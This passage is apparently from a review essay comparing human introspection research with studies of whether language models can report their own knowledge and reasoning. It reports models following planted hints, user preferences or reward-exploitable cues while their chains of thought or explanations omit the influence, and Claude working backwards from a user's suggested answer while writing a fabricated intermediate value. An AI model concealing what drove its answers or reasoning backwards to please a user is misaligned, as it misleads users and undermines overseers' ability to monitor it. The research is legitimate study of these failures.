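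In some of models' recall errors, the right answer seems to lose narrowly to a wrong one, and in others it seems too weak to compete. Neither kind is quite like a TOT, because the model still gives an answer. A student who thinks of *sexton* rejects it and is left without a word, whereas Gemma gives the wrong answer "BMW".

### Can a model tell that it knows?

Tests of the feeling of knowing begin after a person fails to recall an answer, but the main experiments on models test whether a model can predict that it will answer correctly. These experiments show whether a model has some sense of what it knows, but not whether it can detect a stored answer that it can't produce.

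Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided asking models to describe themselves, because their training data contains so many human self-descriptions. He instead adapted tests designed for animals. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many right as possible. A model that can detect its own confidence should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

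Many of the 17 models, released in 2024 and 2025, did this to some extent, and newer models generally did better, but the effect was weak. After Ackerman allowed for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between answering a question and having got it right earlier was at most 0.3. The correlation between answering and confidence reached nearly 0.5 when he measured confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities had favoured one option. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough to beat both its own score and the teammate's, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two sets of questions.

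Models also relied on what questions looked like, which often misled them. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. As in the experiment where people reported more TOTs after hearing that the questions were easy, an expectation about difficulty affected the judgment.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and has to give a different one without seeing the first. To succeed, it must work out what it would have answered. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Models that did well at this game didn't reliably do well at the other. Ackerman compares this mismatch to a TOT, in which people can sense that they know a word but can't say what it is.

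Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Simple agreement between the two is misleading, because a model that gets 90% of answers right can reach 90% agreement by always claiming to know. They therefore used a sensitivity score from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know and $F$ is the same share for questions it got wrong, the score is

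$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means that the claims carry no information. (The values of $H$ and $F$ below follow from other figures in the paper.)

| Model | Claimed to know, answer right ($H$) | Claimed to know, answer wrong ($F$) | Simple agreement | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 85% | 0.94 |
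| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 91% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 82% | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 23% | 15% | 63% | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, after training | 71% | 31% | 70% | 1.02 |

Gemini had the highest agreement and the lowest sensitivity of the three commercial models, because it claimed to know nearly everything. The last row shows the effect of a training method that Park and colleagues used on five small models. They made many randomly altered copies of each model and moved the original towards the copies that scored best at answering correctly and at judging whether they knew the answer. All five models reached a sensitivity of about 0.9 or 1.0.

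Park and colleagues tested whether the trained models relied on how familiar a question was by teaching a small Qwen model facts about invented events. They then trained its judgments on ordinary trivia only. Its sensitivity on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and they conclude that cue familiarity can't explain the improvement. This conclusion holds for familiarity from the model's original training. But they had taught the model only half of the question-and-answer pairs, and it got about half of the questions right. If those were mostly the questions it had been taught, it could have judged well by detecting which questions it had seen.

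Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, found that teaching a model new facts can make it worse at judging which questions it can answer. Accuracy rose in all seven models they taught, but this judgment got worse in six. They measured it by the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher "yes, I can answer" score than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is chance. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while this measure fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Training the judgments afterwards reversed the decline and kept most of the new knowledge.

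This resembles the split between retrieval and feeling that Schwartz proposed for people. Fu and colleagues also found that the judgment depended most on activations about two-thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier work had traced the recall of facts to about one-third of the way through. They don't take this difference as proof of a separate mechanism.

They also looked for a counterpart to Koriat's accessibility account. They gave a model increasing amounts of its own working on a mathematics problem and asked whether it could solve the problem. As the model saw more working, its judgments moved towards a firm yes or a firm no. On Koriat's account, more material should strengthen the feeling of knowing even when the material is wrong, but some of the model's judgments fell. The researchers also measured how well the earlier judgments predicted the model's final yes or no,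 not whether its solution was right, so we can conclude little about accuracy from the result.

### A familiar name

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one source of such judgments in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built an approximate copy of the model whose internal units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how features affect one another, then tested the results by suppressing or adding features in the original model. They report signs of primitive "metacognitive" circuits that let the model track the extent of its own knowledge.

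One of these circuits makes declining to answer the default. When a question contains a well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses this to explain some invented answers. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress "I don't know" even when the model lacks the particular fact, in which case the model makes something up.

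In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar signals in Google's Gemma models. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly but could make the model invent an answer.

The circuit closely resembles cue familiarity in people, especially the version proposed by Koriat and Levy-Sadot, in which familiarity determines whether people go on to search their memory. A familiar name makes the model act as if it had the answer, just as seeing *river* twice made people feel closer to remembering *candle* even when the repetition hadn't helped them learn it. An invented fact about Karpathy would then be the counterpart of an illusory TOT.

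This evidence is in one way better than any from people, because the researchers changed the signal itself and left the question alone, whereas repeating a cue may also change what people recall. But the signal may reflect more than familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as detecting whether the model can recall facts about someone, so it could depend partly on those facts. It would still be a signal about the person and not about the particular fact in question. It is also unclear how widely the circuit operates. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming that they are typical.

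A refusal produced in this way depends on something inside the model, so it isn't reconstruction, but it doesn't come from checking for the answer either. Users may learn little from it that they couldn't guess. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names models recognise, found that refusals were common for little-known people and almost absent for famous ones. Some models never refused and wrote a confident biography of anyone. Someone who knew only how famous a person was could have predicted much of this.

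## Reasons given after the answer

A memory test can check whether someone knows an answer, but not what made them give it. Psychologists addressed this by supplying the cause themselves. An experimenter can push people towards an answer, measure how well the push works, and then see whether they mention it when giving their reasons.

### People explaining their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments of this kind and added several of their own. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as *ocean–moon* and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. When the experimenters asked for reasons, the students almost never mentioned the pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall them. They said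 Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had affected their answers, about a third of the students agreed that they probably had, but these reports didn't match the pairs' actual effects. Depending on the answer, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from zero to 244% of the number whom the pairs had probably influenced.

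In another study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

The review also describes a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Some people first saw a weight twirling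 on a cord, which Maier knew to be a useless hint, and all of them credited it instead of the useful one.

People can also report a cause that had no effect. When students watched a film while a power saw ran outside, the noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause behaviour of that kind, not by remembering how it came about. This explains both sorts of error, because noise seems a plausible reason to dislike a film and a place on a table seems an implausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings. It also explains why people are often right. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them will give the correct reason because it is obvious to everyone.

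Nisbett and Wilson's argument is about mental processes. They accept that people have a great deal of private knowledge about the *contents* of their minds, such as what they are attending to or what they plan to do. Their view therefore doesn't settle the dispute about TOTs, which are feelings about what memory contains. They note that when the question is about memory, people seem more aware that they can't observe their own mental processes. For example, someone asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name usually says that it just came to them.

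### Observers who guess the same reasons

Nisbett ran the paper's most informative experiment with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, mentioned a serious car accident, or said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of these five factors had influenced each rating. Observers who had never seen a file answered the same questions from one-line descriptions, such as "Suppose you knew that someone was quite physically attractive."

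The experimenters could work out the true effect of a detail by comparing the ratings of readers who had seen it with those of readers who hadn't. The table gives correlations.

| Rating | Readers' reports compared with true effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

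The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. Everyone knows that good academic credentials make a person seem intelligent. The other three rows are stronger evidence that readers and observers relied on the same general beliefs, because the readers' wrong answers were the ones the observers expected them to give. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers given a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues set a similar standard for models, requiring a model's report about itself to be more accurate than an outsider's.

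There are good reasons to doubt how much this comparison proves. Each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. Each woman also read only one version of the file, while the actual effect of the spilled coffee was measured by comparing groups. So one woman could be right that the coffee put her off even if it made no difference on average.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters expected. It also argues that agreement between participants and observers doesn't alone show a lack of access, because people who could observe their own reasons would still agree with observers who guessed well. Other critics complained that the original paper never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and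 they found signs of access when they reanalysed the data about the job applicant.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish, and that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect, and most of the influences they expected to work had no effect.

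The experiments show that people can give fluent and confident reasons that are wrong, and that someone who wasn't there can often come up with the same reasons. They don't show that people never have access to their reasons.

### Carrying the one

Researchers can sometimes trace the cause of a model's answer, as well as plant a cause themselves. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it uses two parallel paths.

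- **Rough size.** Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5, as if the model had looked up 6 + 9 in a memorised table.

Claude answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same two paths, neither of which includes carrying a 1.

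The reply looks like a reconstruction. Anyone who learned addition at school could have written it after seeing "36 + 59 = 95", and would have made the same mistake, just as the observers in the job experiment shared the readers' mistakes. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the model's mistake to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written, but it learns to add through whatever internal adjustments make its answers right, so nothing in training makes the explanation match the method.

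The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers traced how the model produced the answer, not how it produced the explanation. Their method also reveals only part of a model's computation, so they may have missed a weaker path that resembles carrying. The reply was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But this is weak evidence of direct access, because someone who saw only the sum would have included that step too.

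The last-digit path is well supported. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is the volume number plus 1959. It helps Claude predict 1995 as the year of volume 36. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

Other models also seem to add in ways not taught at school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining the numbers' positions on the helix, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

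### Explanations that leave out a planted cause

Researchers can rarely trace a whole answer in this way, so most tests of models' explanations introduce a cause deliberately, as the psychologists did. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which also tries to train models to explain themselves better, gives an example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and answers a question about it. The researcher then inserts one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. A faithful explanation should give the secrecy as a reason if the answer changes, and not otherwise.

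In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested the explanations that models give after answering. Three small models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the question and settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. Eftekharizadeh then asked each model why it had chosen its answer.

| Model | Increase in choosing the expert's wrong option | Explanations that attributed the answer to the expert |
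|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points | 6.43% |

Even the highest figure overstates how often a model admitted the influence. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 3.12% of cases when its answer had followed the expert's opinion. When it had resisted the opinion, it mentioned the expert in 16.70% of cases, usually to disagree. Explanations were limited to 48 tokens, but a check of all 8,464, including those of a fourth model, found only seven that were cut off just before they would have named the expert, far too few to explain the low rates.

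These models could have explained their answers better without access to their activations. The expert's opinion was still in the conversation when they wrote their explanations, and a reader who saw it followed by the same wrong answer would suspect a connection. The students who said "Tide" could likewise still recall the word pairs. In both cases the cause was available, but it wasn't something people normally give as a reason. The omission therefore shows that an explanation can be less informative than a careful reader's guess, but not whether a model has access to its own computation.

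The question "Why did you choose B?" is also ambiguous. It can be a request for what led to the choice or for reasons to think B is correct. Someone answering an exam question would usually give reasons to think B is correct, and a model may do the same. A user can't learn from that reply whether the model relied on a planted opinion.

A mention of the expert would not prove direct access either, because the expert's opinion is a plausible cause whether or not it had any effect. The useless hint in Maier's experiment is a good control for this reason. A test of explanations needs cases in which the planted sentence is present but makes no difference, to see whether the model still cites it as a cause.

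### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation written after an answer can't have caused it, but a chain of thought can because it comes before the answer. A chain of thought may therefore lead to the answer even if it gives a false account of where one of its steps came from.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a case like this, in which Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude can't calculate that cosine without a tool, but the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The trace showed that it had reached this figure by dividing the user's 4 by 5, not by calculating a cosine. The written 0.8 then helped produce the final answer of 4. When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, Claude's reasoning arrived at the new number instead. On an easier problem that required the square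 root of 0.64, the trace showed a real calculation, and a false suggestion didn't change the final answer.

Researchers test how much a chain of thought matters by editing it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes work from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors and examines what the model writes next. It links the causal role of a chain of thought to the difficulty of the task.

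Planted-cause tests instead check whether the chain of thought mentions an influence on the answer. The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. As Young recounts, they gave models worked examples whose correct options followed a telltale pattern, or added an authority's opinion. These features changed the answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs.

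| Test | Model | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 (lowest of 12) | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 (highest of 12) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

The newer figures look much better, but the tests may not be comparable. In related work, Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Across the 12 models, acknowledgment was lowest for consistency hints (35.5%) and hints that appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

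Young also ran a keyword search for acknowledgments of the influence, which found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in their final answers. A simpler possibility is that the models write the final answer for someone who wants the solution and not an account of how it was reached. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses information that the model had already written in its chain of thought.

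Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks where a hint made the reward easy to collect. The models learned to use the hints, but by Young's account their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought in Chen and colleagues' study also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and detail aren't signs that a chain of thought is complete.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, applied a stricter test to 15 newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. Because a chain of thought can mention a hint without admitting to following it, they looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to someone's preference, such as their politics. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email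 search. In both places, it was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material.

Let $F$ be the share of answers that follow the preference, and $V$ the share of *those* in which the chain of thought records the decision to do so. The share of all cases in which a model follows the preference without recording the decision is then

$$U = F(1 - V)$$

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those cases, $U$ is 0.2, or one case in five. A model that rarely follows the preference has a low $U$ even if its reasoning never records the decision, as happened with the OLMo models when the preference came from a tool.

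All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. In a separate check, all 11 models tested could usually identify the preference when asked, so they weren't simply failing to understand it. An instruction to credit every source narrowed the gap in $U$ between user and tool for seven models, but widened it for four. In the Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they became less open about the user's preferences, rather than more open about the tool's.

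Gema and colleagues then asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to judge whether an answer had been tailored. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer improved the score by at most 0.02 when the preference came from the user, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. This limits how useful chains of thought are as evidence in practice, at least for subtle influences. Neither 2026 study of chains of thought covers the leading closed models.

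A model's activations may reveal more than its chain of thought does. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an earlier study that used probes on a model's activations to predict whether it would use a hint. The probes did about as well as a monitor that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied after the chain of thought was complete did better. The model therefore contained this information, though it may not have been able to use it to report on itself.

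### What a later explanation can read

How much of that information could reach an explanation written later depends on how the layers connect. Let $h_t^{(l)}$ be the activations at position $t$ in the text after layer $l$. Leaving out the details of the calculation, each layer computes

$$h_t^{(l)} = F_l\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, h_2^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_t^{(l-1)}\right)$$

A model's explanation can draw on activations from when it gave the answer, because the activations at each position depend on the previous layer's activations at that position and every earlier one. Storing these activations or recomputing them makes no difference if the text hasn't changed, since the same model computes essentially the same activations from the same text.

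But the formula also sets a limit, since information moves up at least one layer each time it passes from one position to another. Suppose an 80-layer model comes to favor "sextant" over "astrolabe" at layer 70. That result can affect later words only through layers 71 to 80. Writing a longer explanation doesn't help, because passing the result from word to word only moves it higher. When the model writes later words, it can't look up the scores computed after layer 80, so it can't check how close the two words finally were. Lower layers may already contain a rough version of the result, which would be easier to use.

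Information from later layers can return to the first layer only through the text. Once the program has picked "sextant", that word enters at the first layer and the model can process it in full. If the model had written "astrolabe or sextant?" in a chain of thought, "astrolabe" would also be available at every layer. Written reasoning therefore has an advantage over activations as a record, if it is accurate.

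Models use activations from earlier positions to get information that the text doesn't state. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. At the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the last word of the second line, but only when the researchers did so at the line break. The later words had drawn on a plan that the text didn't yet show. The researchers found such plans in about half of the poems they examined.

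Their traces also suggest that results computed in late layers are the hardest to use at later positions. A model usually fetches information from earlier positions in its early layers, then does most of the remaining computation at the current position. If explanations work the same way, they could easily draw on the topic of a question or an early candidate answer, but seldom on the final steps of a decision.

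Some chat programs delete the chain of thought from the conversation once the model has answered. If the user then asks for an explanation, the model processes a conversation in which the answer directly follows the question, and the activations at the answer no longer reflect the deleted reasoning. The model can infer what that reasoning might have been, but it has no record of it. The same problem arises when one model explains another model's answer, because it can draw only on the activations it produces when it processes the text itself.

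### Looking for access that a model uses

A model that could have read its earlier computation may still have worked from the text alone. Eftekharizadeh tried to find out which had happened by looking inside the models whose explanations hadn't mentioned the expert. Such an explanation could leave out the expert's opinion whether or not the computation behind it used that opinion.

One test copied activations from the moment of answering into the computation of the explanation. This changed what the model was about to write, but it is weak evidence that explanations use those activations, because most of the change came from inserting foreign activations at all, whatever they represented. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a *different* option had almost the same effect (0.189, compared with 0.194), and the difference was indistinguishable from zero after a correction for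 a misalignment in the text.

Eftekharizadeh also looked for a pattern in the activations that showed which option the expert had named. In all three models the pattern was easy to find and accounted for more than 90% of the relevant variation. Eftekharizadeh then erased it at the position where the model gave its answer. The largest effect on the explanation, in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's opinion. Most of that small effect was unrelated to the expert's choice, since erasing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which couldn't represent the choice, produced 61–76% of it.

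The paper concludes that access is "not established", which is weaker than saying that it doesn't exist. The tests changed particular activations in particular ways, and an explanation might depend on others. The expert's sentence also remained in the prompt, so an explanation could have drawn on it without going through the answer. A fourth, smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one version of the test. But the edit that replaced the real pattern with another was about three to twelve times as large as the comparison edits, and a larger change to a model's activations may have a larger effect regardless of what it represents.

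## Reports that beat an outside observer

Researchers can test for privileged access by giving a model and an outsider the same evidence about the model's behaviour and comparing how well they describe that behaviour. Nisbett and Bellows made this comparison with people, but their observers had only one-line descriptions. With language models, researchers can give the outsider thousands of examples.

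### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they hadn't yet given. For example, they told a model to suppose it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of its response. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right reply is "u". The researchers asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the word "suppose" and complete the sentence. Other questions asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. Models had to reply without a chain of thought. The researchers then gave the same model the original prompt in a separate conversation to see what it did.

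Without training, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common response. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first one's behaviour. They then tested both on new kinds of prompt.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
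|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Neither model was more accurate in both comparisons, so the results don't simply reflect one model being the better predictor. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than another model did.

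In a further test, the researchers took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. It had seen no examples of predictions about the new behaviour, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

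Models couldn't predict properties of their own long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5%. The second failure matters more for explanations, because a model that can predict that a hint would change its answer has some information about the answer's cause.

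### Simulation and similarity

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. The middle layers would work out "Fuji", and later layers would extract the "u". This would explain the models' trouble with long answers, since a model can't work out a whole story before it writes its first token.

A simulated answer depends on the model's internal states, but it reveals only what the model would output, not why. Similarly, a person can check whether they know a word by trying to recall it, which Koriat thinks is the only way to find out. If they succeed, they learn that they know the word, but not how they retrieved it.

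Simulation also raises the question of whether only the model itself has the advantage or whether any sufficiently similar model would have it too. You might predict what your identical twin will order in a restaurant by asking yourself what you would order, and you could be right without any access to your twin's mind.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with grammar. (They also worked on the temperature experiment described earlier.) A model's own preference between two sentences, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", is easy to measure from the probabilities it gives them:

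$$D = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured its stated preference $M$ from the probabilities of its possible replies. They calculated how well model A's stated preferences matched model B's probabilities for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If A can access its own probabilities, $M_A$ should match $D_A$ better than it matches $D_B$, even when B is nearly the same model.

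The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model trained from different random settings. The models judged grammar well both in their stated preferences and in the probabilities they assigned, but the two matched only weakly, with correlations of at most 0.25. A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of closely related models. After accounting for how similar the models were, the researchers found no sign that a model's reports matched its own probabilities better than another model's. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result, even with nonsense text that had no right answer.

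This conflicts with *Looking Inward* less than it seems to. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to report on themselves, and their questions were about English. A model doesn't need to use its own probabilities to judge which sentence is better English, even if it can. The result is good evidence that such answers don't come directly from a model's probabilities, but weaker evidence about what a model could report if asked about itself. It does expose a gap in the earlier experiment, since Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar their models were.

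Lindsey takes the two results together to mean that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned abstractions. He thinks this doesn't show any explicit awareness of their own processing. On that reading, a model predicts itself much as you predict what you will order at a restaurant, by consulting your tastes rather than watching yourself choose.

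Later comparisons have had mixed results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would show various behaviours. When they could see a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, while another model's predictions from the same record correlated at 0.28. Models also predicted themselves no better from their own records than from another model's.

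*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite for explanations. The researchers replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and tested which explanation better helped a third model predict the first model's behaviour. The model's own explanation consistently helped more, even when the other model was stronger. But all the substitutes came from other model families, so the comparison can't show whether an explanation from a model in the same family would have helped as much.

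### Weights that nobody wrote down

Predicting an answer doesn't require knowing what produced it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore gave models causes to report, using the hidden-weight design that Atkinson and colleagues later adopted. Each of their 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, had five random weights between −100 and 100. A chooser takes the option with the higher score:

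$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on a feature and $x_i$ is the option's value on that feature, rescaled so that features are comparable. The made-up numbers below show how a choice follows from the weights.

| Feature | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −36 |
| Ceiling height | 80 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −40 |
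| Natural light | 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +8 |
| Quiet | −35 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −14 |
| Walkability | 45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +18 |

A scores 64 points lower than B under Macbeth's weights, so Macbeth picks B. Most people would pick A, which is larger, brighter, quieter and more walkable. The training example includes the two condos and Macbeth's choice of B, but not the weights.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each chooser. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they showed a model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each feature, without letting it state a choice. An accurate report for Macbeth would be close to −60, 80, 20, −35 and 45.

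| Correlation between reported and learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report other choosers' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain these results. Macbeth was as likely to prefer small condos as large ones, so a model that guessed ordinary human tastes would do no better than chance. The original models had the same common sense, and their reports were nearly worthless, as the top row shows. The models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices either, because those choices weren't in the conversation. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite a study of people in which reported and actual weights correlated at about 0.80.

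Stored self-knowledge could still explain the results. Someone who has watched a friend turn down large, quiet flats fifty times can describe the friend's tastes without introspecting. Similarly, training the models to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught them how to describe his preferences. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and don't claim that the models introspected. The experiment also didn't compare the models with an outside observer who had the same evidence. Such an observer could estimate the weights statistically from the 50 choices, much as the researchers did.

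Training on reports also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. When GPT-4o chose for new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. But here, general beliefs about what people like could have guided both the choices and the reports.

### Training models to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about a model's internal workings. In one task, they took a pattern from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and inserted it into an explainer model's input as if it were a word. The explainer had to describe what kind of text produces the pattern. If the pattern is active for Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good description is "city names". They compared the scores of several explainers, including a copy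 of Llama 3.1 8B itself, with higher scores indicating better descriptions.

| Explainer | Score on single features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model being explained) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations translated first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

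The model described its own activations better than Qwen or a much larger Llama did. It reached 71–89% of its final scores with only 0.8% of the training data.

But any model reads its own representations more easily than an unrelated model's, because they are already in a form it can use. The table fits this explanation well. Closely related models did about as well as the model itself, and the larger Llama improved greatly once the researchers had matched the other model's activations to its own. The explainer's advantage is also more like fluency in a language than observation of its own thoughts, because the researchers gave it the pattern and it didn't have to notice anything about itself.

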